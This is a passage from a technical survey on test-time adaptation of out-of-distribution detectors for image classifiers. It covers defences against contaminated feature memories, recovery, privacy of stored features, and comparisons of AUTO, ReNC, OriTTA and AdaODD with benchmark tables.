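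Similar concerns have led to stricter rules about which test features vision-language models store to improve classification. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models*, observe that wrong labels make such stores very sensitive to outliers. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that having too few entries can also hurt, so an engineer can't simply keep tightening the rule. *RADC* (2026) measures both how clearly an image's features separate the classes and how much they vary across several views of the image. An OOD detector could similarly require a stable score across altered copies of an image, as in the defence that worked well for Su and colleagues, but each copy needs another pass through the network.

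Searching the memory for unusual entries is less promising. *MEMSAD* (2026), which studies the memories of language-model agents, tested Mahalanobis distance as a way to find malicious entries. This method wrongly flagged 96.4% of the harmless entries because they were so varied. A memory of suspected outliers is likely to be at least as varied.

The $\nu/(1-\nu)$ bound directly motivates limiting each source's share of the stored entries. If no account can supply more than 1% of them, an attacker needs many accounts to have much influence. However, the system must know where inputs come from, and a busy hospital may be underrepresented. The limit is useless if all inputs come from one camera that an attacker can stand in front of.

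Expiry eventually removes bad entries, but it also gives new inputs more influence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the training features permanently, let test features expire after a period long enough to cover normal variation, and apply the per-source limit to what remains.

An engineer can also limit the memory's effect by computing the static and adapted scores on the same scale and using the lower one. As long as the threshold stays fixed, the memory can then cause extra rejections but cannot make the detector accept an input that the static score rejects. This would also stop AdaODD from accepting close copies of stored outliers. The detector would lose whatever it gained from stored ID features, but that gain is probably small. An attacker could still make the detector reject valid inputs, so this option suits systems where missing an outlier is the more serious error.

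### Detecting damage and recovering

Kloft and Laskov suggest letting the detector learn from new inputs only once there are enough to estimate the rate of wrong rejections reliably, for example after 24 hours. An engineer could use this delay to test an OOD detector's update by scoring the same held-out ID images with the old and new memories, and block the update if the new memory rejects too many more of them. The detector would learn a day late, and the test requires labelled images that never enter the memory.

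An overall rejection rate can hide damage to a single class. If a class makes up 0.1% of 1,000 held-out images, rejecting all of its images adds only one rejection. With 20 images from each of 1,000 classes, the engineer could check every class separately. ResNet-50 features for all 20,000 images would take up about 160 megabytes. The engineer should also include a few known outliers, since ID images can't show whether the detector has started to miss outliers.

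The recalibration described in the previous section can hide damage to the memory. If the system continually adjusts its threshold to accept 95% of held-out images, it will keep rejecting about 5% of them even if the memory is corrupted. The engineer should therefore set an alarm for changes in the threshold, or measure the rejection rate at the original threshold.

Even a good alarm may not reveal the cause. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can't be used to tell a change in ID inputs from new outliers that resemble the least typical ID inputs. Someone has to label a sample to find out which has happened. Suppose a detector must wrongly reject no more than 10% of ID inputs, even if those inputs have changed. If the real cause is outliers of this kind, making up 5% of inputs, the detector can catch at most 69% of them.

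While that person investigates, the system can fall back on the static score, which contaminated memories don't affect. This score needs its own threshold, which the team should set on held-out images and test regularly. In Balachandran's tests, a static detector calibrated on training data wrongly rejected 19.4% of ID inputs instead of the intended 10%.

To recover, the team needs a saved version of the memory from before the damage. Signing each version lets the system detect later tampering, but doesn't show that the entries were correct when they were signed. Recording the source, time and original score of every entry also helps. In AdaODD, deleting an attacker's entries may not be enough, because they may have caused the detector to store other wrong entries. Replaying the log without the attacker's inputs removes these too. RTL doesn't have these indirect effects because its original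 scores come from a static detector, so subtracting the attacker's terms from its sums is enough.

### What stored features reveal about users

All of these records raise a privacy problem because the features come from users' inputs. Research on feature inversion has shown that a network trained on pairs of images and features can often reconstruct a blurred but recognisable version of the original image from its feature. How much it recovers depends on which network and layer produced the feature. Dividing a feature by its length, as AdaODD does, offers little protection because it preserves the feature's direction.

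Someone who has an image and access to the same classifier can compute the image's feature and look for a match in the memory, so they may not need to reconstruct anything. A match could reveal that a particular patient's scan passed through the hospital. OODD's queue may be especially sensitive because it keeps the most unusual inputs, and a scan of a rare condition may be easier to connect to a person than an ordinary one.

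RTL's running sums mix many inputs, so they reveal much less about any one of them. But someone who obtains copies of the sums from just before and just after a single input is added can subtract one from the other to recover that input's feature, except for its sign, which the second sum usually determines. Updating in large batches and restricting access to saved versions reduce this risk. The same precautions apply to averages such as PROTON's.

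A full log helps security by making rollback and investigation possible, but it weakens privacy because it keeps users' features long after the memory has discarded them. A team should set one retention period for the memory, its backups and the log, even though it then can't replay anything older. It should encrypt all three and treat them as carefully as the original images. If users can ask for their data to be deleted, the team needs to link each entry to its source and store the links separately, so that a thief who takes the memory doesn't also learn whose data it holds.

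## Comparing fixed-classifier and weight-updating methods

Updating a classifier's weights can change its features, which a memory can't do, but it can also change its class predictions. AUTO is a useful comparison because it updates weights specifically to detect OOD inputs and has two safeguards for the original classes.

### How AUTO works

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, a different team from the one behind OODD, update a trained classifier one image at a time. Before deployment, an engineer computes the classifier's softmax confidence on its training images and sets two cut-offs from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

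$$m_{\text{in}}=\mu+k_1\sigma,\qquad m_{\text{out}}=\mu-k_2\sigma$$

The usual settings are $k_1=0$ and $k_2=3$. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the cut-offs are about 0.998 and 0.964. For each test image, AUTO does the following:

1. It computes the image's score with the current weights.
2. If the score is above $m_{\text{in}}$, it treats the image as ID and stores it in a bank that holds one image per class, replacing the previous image for the predicted class. The bank starts with training images. The weights don't change.
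3. If the score is below $m_{\text{out}}$, it treats the image as OOD, takes two gradient steps and lowers $m_{\text{out}}$.
4. If the score is between the cut-offs, it learns nothing from the image.

The gradient steps reduce a sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{id}}+L_{\text{ood}}+0.1\,L_{\text{SC}}$$

$L_{\text{ood}}$ pushes the classifier to give the suspected outlier equal probabilities for all classes. $L_{\text{id}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the stored images, so the classifier keeps training on its original task. $L_{\text{SC}}$, the consistency term, compares the current classifier with a frozen copy of the original and is zero if both predict the same class for the suspected outlier. If the original predicts "cat" and the current classifier gives "truck" 50% and "cat" 30%, the term is $0.5-0.3+0.2=0.4$, and reducing it moves probability back towards "cat". This matters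 when the suspected outlier is actually an ID image.

Such mistakes are likely at first. Classifiers are usually more confident about their training images than about new ones, so many ordinary test images probably score below 0.964. AUTO lowers the cut-off, $m_{\text{out}}$, by averaging in the score of each suspected outlier. For example, if the cut-off is 0.90 after nine suspected outliers and the next one scores 0.50, the cut-off falls to 0.86. The cut-off never rises, which suits a classifier whose confidence falls as it trains on outliers, but AUTO might learn nothing from a later kind of outlier that gets higher scores.

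AUTO updates only the last of the network's four blocks. Yang and colleagues compared this with other choices on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-34.

| Weights updated | FPR95 | ID accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.53% | 77.51% | 1× |
| Final classification layer | 80.01% | 78.02% | 1.5× |
| Normalisation layers | 20.21% | 77.32% | 3.1× |
| Last block | 11.85% | 77.90% | 3.4× |
| All | 35.46% | 64.57% | 11.2× |

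Updating only the final layer barely helped, since the features stayed the same. Updating every weight could change the classifier enough to worsen its performance on its original task.

### What AUTO gains and what it costs

AUTO's FPR95 of 11.85% is an average over six OOD collections. It was at most 18.1% on five of them but 46.3% on the Places365 scenes. The small rise in accuracy, from 77.51% to 77.90%, also deserves little weight because it depends on the scoring method. Accuracy rose with the energy score but fell slightly, to 77.16%, with softmax confidence, which gave an FPR95 of 13.29%.

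AUTO reduced accuracy more on some other networks. With WideResNet on CIFAR-100, it reached an FPR95 of 17.55%, but accuracy fell from 75.84% to 73.71%. (The paper's text gives the loss as 1.13 points, but its table implies 2.13.) On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.12% to 73.38% with ResNet-50 but rose from 78.01% to 79.45% with a vision transformer. A team therefore can't assume that the safeguards will work equally well on its own network.

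The damage is much worse without safeguards. Training ResNet-34 on suspected outliers alone cut its CIFAR-100 accuracy to 65.92%, an example of catastrophic forgetting, and gave a poor FPR95 of 60.26%. Adding the bank restored accuracy to 77.55% and cut FPR95 to 12.54%. The consistency term improved accuracy by only another 0.35 points and FPR95 by 0.7 points, so an engineer short of computing time could try leaving it out.

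These tests used equal numbers of ID and OOD images. When only 10% of images were OOD, FPR95 was 77.8% on Places365, barely better than the 81.5% without updates, and 44.9% on textures. Another table in the same paper gives an average FPR95 of 13.14% over all six collections at that proportion. The two sets of results can't come from the same set-up, because the Places365 and textures figures alone would make the average at least 20%. AUTO's performance when outliers are rare is therefore unknown.

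AUTO also did worse on mixed outliers, with an FPR95 of 42.2% when house numbers and Places365 scenes arrived together, compared with an average of about 25% when they were tested separately. AdaODD benefited from mixing in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where combining four OOD collections cut its FPR95 on textures from 15.8% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that AdaODD can store examples of each kind of outlier separately, while AUTO has to fit them all with the same weights.

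A team that can retrain before deployment can instead train the classifier with a large collection of other images as example outliers, then keep it fixed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, this gave an FPR95 of 2.93% with the energy score, better than AUTO's 6.47%, but on CIFAR-100 it gave 53.02%. Results may depend heavily on how well the example outliers resemble the real ones.

### Updating weights when ID inputs have changed

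SODA and ATTA learn from both suspected ID and suspected OOD inputs. ATTA detects unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel in road scenes. It first estimates whether the whole image differs from the training images, for example because of fog, and adjusts the normalisation layers accordingly. It then trains on labels it has generated for individual pixels. Together, these steps distinguish a change in conditions from a new kind of object.

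AUTO doesn't make that distinction. When Yang and colleagues applied noise, blur and other corruptions to the CIFAR-100 images and used Places365 as the outliers, AUTO had an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 3.2%, so it rated almost every corrupted ID image as more likely to be an outlier than almost every Places365 scene. Accuracy on the corrupted images stayed at about 20% with AUTO, but rose to 59% with Tent, which trains the model to make more confident predictions. Updating weights helps with changed ID inputs only if the training objective is designed for them.

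In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a method called ReNC. Late in training, features tend to cluster tightly around their class averages, which point in nearly the same directions as the final layer's weights. Because of this "neural collapse", ReNC can use those weights as class averages without any training data. It scores each input by its similarity to the nearest of these averages, splits the batch's scores into two compact groups, and treats the less similar group as OOD.

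ReNC then updates the network using only the suspected ID inputs. The update makes the network's predictions on these inputs more confident, pulls their features towards the nearest class average and discourages the network from assigning too many inputs to one class. The class averages also move gradually towards the new features. When the averages stayed fixed, pulling features towards them gave little or no benefit on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

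The next table shows some of the results. The ID column counts images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. The "-C" datasets contain corrupted images.

| ID images | OOD images | ID, before and after | OOD rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | House numbers | 63.5%, 77.0% | 90.9%, 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | 61.3%, 70.3% | 76.6%, 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | House numbers | 26.3%, 41.0% | 91.7%, 78.2% |
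| CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C | 25.8%, 35.6% | 87.9%, 76.8% |
| ImageNet-C | House numbers | 11.6%, 36.7% | 82.0%, 97.9% |

The ID figures rise substantially in every row. A fixed classifier could raise them only by rejecting fewer correctly classified images, and some of ReNC's gain may also come from this because its threshold moves. This is a particular concern on CIFAR-100-C, where ReNC also accepts many more outliers. Lin and colleagues don't report FPR95 or AUROC, which would show how much the ranking improved. They also didn't test streams with fewer than one outlier for every five ID images. With rarer outliers, ReNC could misclassify difficult ID images as the OOD group, as AdaND did.

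### Detecting collapse and resetting the weights

A classifier that learns from its own predictions can collapse, assigning nearly everything to a few classes. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this collapse in a classifier that updates after each image. Its method, OriTTA, changes only the normalisation parameters. It pulls features towards target points, one per class, that it calculates from the original classifier before deployment.

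OriTTA stores one image per class. It starts with synthetic images that the classifier confidently assigns to each class, then replaces them with confidently classified test images. It periodically reclassifies the stored images, which a classifier that still works well should spread evenly across the classes. If more than 25% go to one class, OriTTA restores the original weights and synthetic images. This check doesn't depend on which classes have arrived recently, so a long run of truck images shouldn't trigger it.

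On foggy ImageNet images, three recent methods collapsed in 33%, 62% and 66% of 100 runs, while OriTTA never did. OriTTA's reset rule also helped SAR, an earlier method that has its own. On a sequence of 15 corruptions, with images of the same class arriving together, SAR averaged 21.6% accuracy with about 9,000 resets under its own rule, and 38.5% with three resets under OriTTA's. SAR's rule restored weights saved at the start of the current corruption, which were already damaged, so a team should always keep a copy of the original weights.

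The 25% limit needs adjusting for a classifier with few classes. With three classes, one class must receive at least a third of the stored images, so the rule would trigger a reset at every check. Hwang and colleagues tested only corrupted ID images, not outliers. An outlier with a confident prediction could enter the store, and a classifier could start accepting outliers without collapsing onto a few classes. To catch that failure, a detector would also need labelled outliers.

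### Direct comparisons

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches when they built three weight-updating baselines to compare with AdaODD. When the energy-based baseline detects an outlier, it updates the network to give that input an energy less typical of ID data. The other two pull the features of suspected outliers together and push them away from ID features. The figures are averages over four OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

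| Detector | Static FPR95 | FPR95 with weight updates | Time with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 36.84% | 38.91% | 24.5 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 39.07% | 33.84% | 51.0 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.74% | 20.76% | 24.9 ms |

AdaODD had an FPR95 of 7.17% and took 5.8 ms per image. According to the paper's text, all three baselines improved on their static versions, but the energy detector became worse on average. Its FPR95 fell from 54.4% to 29.0% on house numbers but rose from 10.2% to 50.0% on LSUN. The Mahalanobis comparison is also doubtful, because the static version averages 26.55% on the same four collections in the paper's main results, and updating the weights made it worse than that.

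Zhang and colleagues attribute the unstable results to noisy gradients, since each update uses a single detected outlier. This is plausible, but AUTO also learns from one suspected outlier at a time, and it averaged 4.0% on the corresponding four collections with ResNet-34, even though static nearest neighbours did worse on that network (34.6%) than on AdaODD's ResNet-18. So AUTO's bank and its choice of the last block may matter more than the number of outliers in each update. AdaODD's lead over these three baselines isn't good evidence that fixed-classifier methods are better in general.

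The AUTO paper reports the opposite result. With WideResNet, AUTO had an FPR95 of 9.45% on CIFAR-10 and 17.55% on CIFAR-100, against 18.57% and 62.00% for ETLT, the regression method. ETLT's figures are close to those that Fan and colleagues reported for it with the energy score, but they got better results with softmax confidence, at 12.30% and 51.63%. Compared with those results, AUTO leads by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on CIFAR-100. In both papers, the researchers' own method did better.

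### Why published results can't be ranked

AUTO and AdaODD were also tested on the same four OOD datasets for ImageNet, with the same types of network. Static nearest-neighbour detection performed almost equally in the two papers, so their results are unusually easy to compare. The figures are average FPR95.

| Network | Nearest neighbours, AdaODD paper | Nearest neighbours, AUTO paper | AdaODD | AUTO |
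|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.97% | 55.22% | 15.97% | 13.47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.01% | 38.38% | 16.11% | 19.54% |

AUTO and AdaODD each lead on one network. With ResNet-50, AUTO did better on SUN scenes (9.8% against 18.7%), while AdaODD did better on textures (7.1% against 19.1%), where the nearest-neighbour score that AdaODD starts from was already strong.

Even these differences are too small to show which kind of method is better. AdaODD's stream contained only outliers, while AUTO's also included ID images that AUTO could mistake for outliers. AdaODD's ResNet-50 figure also isn't strictly an FPR95, as explained earlier. Other papers are even harder to compare, since OODD's main results use other networks and OOD collections, and ReNC's results depend on a threshold set for each batch.

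An engineer could compare the two approaches fairly by running both from the same starting weights on the mixed streams described earlier. The results should include classification accuracy before rejection, since FPR95 alone would not show AUTO's drop in accuracy with WideResNet.

### Speed, storage and recovery

With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, an ordinary prediction takes about 5 ms, and AUTO's updates raise the average to about 17 ms. Only suspected outliers trigger gradient steps, so the delay is uneven. If half the images triggered them, each of those images would take nearly 30 ms. The system can return its decision before it starts the update, but the next input may have to wait. In the published algorithm, every gradient step also uses the whole bank, which would be 1,000 images for ImageNet. Storing the output of the frozen blocks for each image in the bank could save time. ReNC took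 about three times as long as its unadapted network, measured in batches of 64.

Weight-updating methods can need less storage than methods that keep a memory of training features. AUTO's bank for ImageNet would take about 150 megabytes as uncompressed images, plus about 100 megabytes for a frozen copy of ResNet-50, while AdaODD's memory starts at 10 gigabytes. However, AUTO stores users' images, which reveal more than features do.

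Saving earlier versions also takes less storage if the method changes only part of the network. The last block of ResNet-50 has about 15 million weights, or 60 megabytes per copy. The network's normalisation layers have about 53,000 adjustable parameters, or 0.2 megabytes, so a method like OriTTA could save a version every minute for a day in about 300 megabytes. However, an engineer can subtract one bad image's effect from RTL's sums but not from updated weights, because the image also changed every later gradient step.

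A team can avoid AUTO's loss of accuracy by taking the class prediction from the original network and only the OOD score from the updated one. Because AUTO freezes the first three blocks, both versions can share them, and only the last block has to run twice, once with the original weights and once with the updated ones. The normalisation averages in the shared blocks must stay frozen too. The updated block then acts as a large add-on module. This keeps predictions stable but prevents adaptation from improving them when ID inputs change.

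### What fixed features make impossible

A memory-based detector such as AdaODD or OODD computes its score from the input's feature $\phi(x)$ and the memory's contents $M$, so $S(x)=g(\phi(x),M)$. If two inputs have the same feature, then for every possible memory

$$\phi(x_1)=\phi(x_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S(x_1)=S(x_2)$$

when the detector scores them at the same moment. No number of stored examples can separate them. For OODD, the limit also covers features that are merely close. Moving a normalised feature by a small distance changes its cosine similarity to any stored entry by at most that distance, and the score is a difference between two such similarities, so

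$$|S(x_1)-S(x_2)|\le 2\,\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert_2$$

Two inputs whose features are 0.05 apart can therefore differ in score by at most 0.10. AdaODD has no such bound, because a small change in the features can replace an ordinary neighbour with one that has ten times the weight.

Updating the weights can remove the overlap between ID and outlier features. Suppose the earlier blocks describe an image with two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the last block outputs the feature $z=u$. An ID image with $(u,v)=(3,0)$ and an outlier with $(3,2)$ both get $z=3$. If training changes the last block to $z=u-0.5v$, their features become 3 and 2, and a detector can tell them apart. But if the earlier blocks had given both images the same $u$ and $v$, AUTO couldn't separate them either, because it doesn't update those blocks.

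A method that can separate two inputs won't necessarily learn to do so. AUTO's initial labels come from scores based on the same features, so it first gives both images the same label. It has to learn about $v$ from other outliers that have a high $v$ and score low enough to trigger an update. If the original classifier scores every outlier like an ID image, AUTO has no useful labels to learn from.

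Some fixed-classifier methods can also distinguish inputs that have the same final feature. DART uses features from several layers, so it can distinguish two inputs that become identical only at the final layer. GOODAT runs altered graphs through the network, which may produce different outputs even if the original graphs had the same feature.

### Whether near OOD results show the limit

If overlapping features were the main obstacle, weight-updating methods should have their clearest advantage on near OOD. There is little evidence that they do. AdaODD and OODD do improve less on near OOD, as expected, but AUTO's main tests don't include a standard near-OOD pair such as CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. AUTO improves much more when it updates the last block rather than the final layer, which shows that changing features can help, but mostly on far OOD.

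ReNC was tested on near OOD and rejected fewer outliers after adapting in both CIFAR pairings. This doesn't disprove the advantage, because ReNC's threshold moved and its updates mainly aim to improve ID classification. It also rejected fewer house numbers with CIFAR-100-C, so the drop isn't specific to near OOD. DynProto's result on SSB-hard, described earlier, shows that a better memory can help without changing the features.

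A team with labelled near outliers can test whether its features or its memory limits detection. It can train a flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, to separate ID from OOD features using correct labels, then test it on outliers from other collections. If this works well, the features are good enough, and the team should improve the memory or its admission rule. If it fails, the team can fine-tune the last block with the same labels. The case for updating weights to detect near outliers is strong only if fine-tuning works much better, and a deployed method would still have to work without the labels.

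### Choosing an approach

| Situation | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The team can't change the weights, or approval covers only the current ones | A memory or a small add-on module | Whether the team can obtain features |
| Class predictions must stay the same, but the team can run extra layers | A memory, then an updated copy of the last block used only for the OOD score | Whether the copy improves detection enough to justify the extra computation |
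| ID inputs have changed and accuracy has dropped | Retraining on labelled examples, or ReNC if labels aren't available | Accuracy and OOD rejection at a fixed ID acceptance rate |
| Weights must update on single images | OriTTA's updates and reset rule, with a separate OOD detector | Performance with real outliers in the stream |
| Outliers are rare | A static detector, then a memory with a strict admission rule | How many ID inputs enter the memory |
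| Near outliers matter most | The labelled test of the features described above | Whether fine-tuning the last block beats a classifier on the original features |
| Every input needs a fast answer | A memory with a small ID dictionary | The slowest response times, not only the average |
| The team may have to remove one input's influence | A memory with a complete log, or RTL's running sums | Whether the detector gives the same scores after removal |
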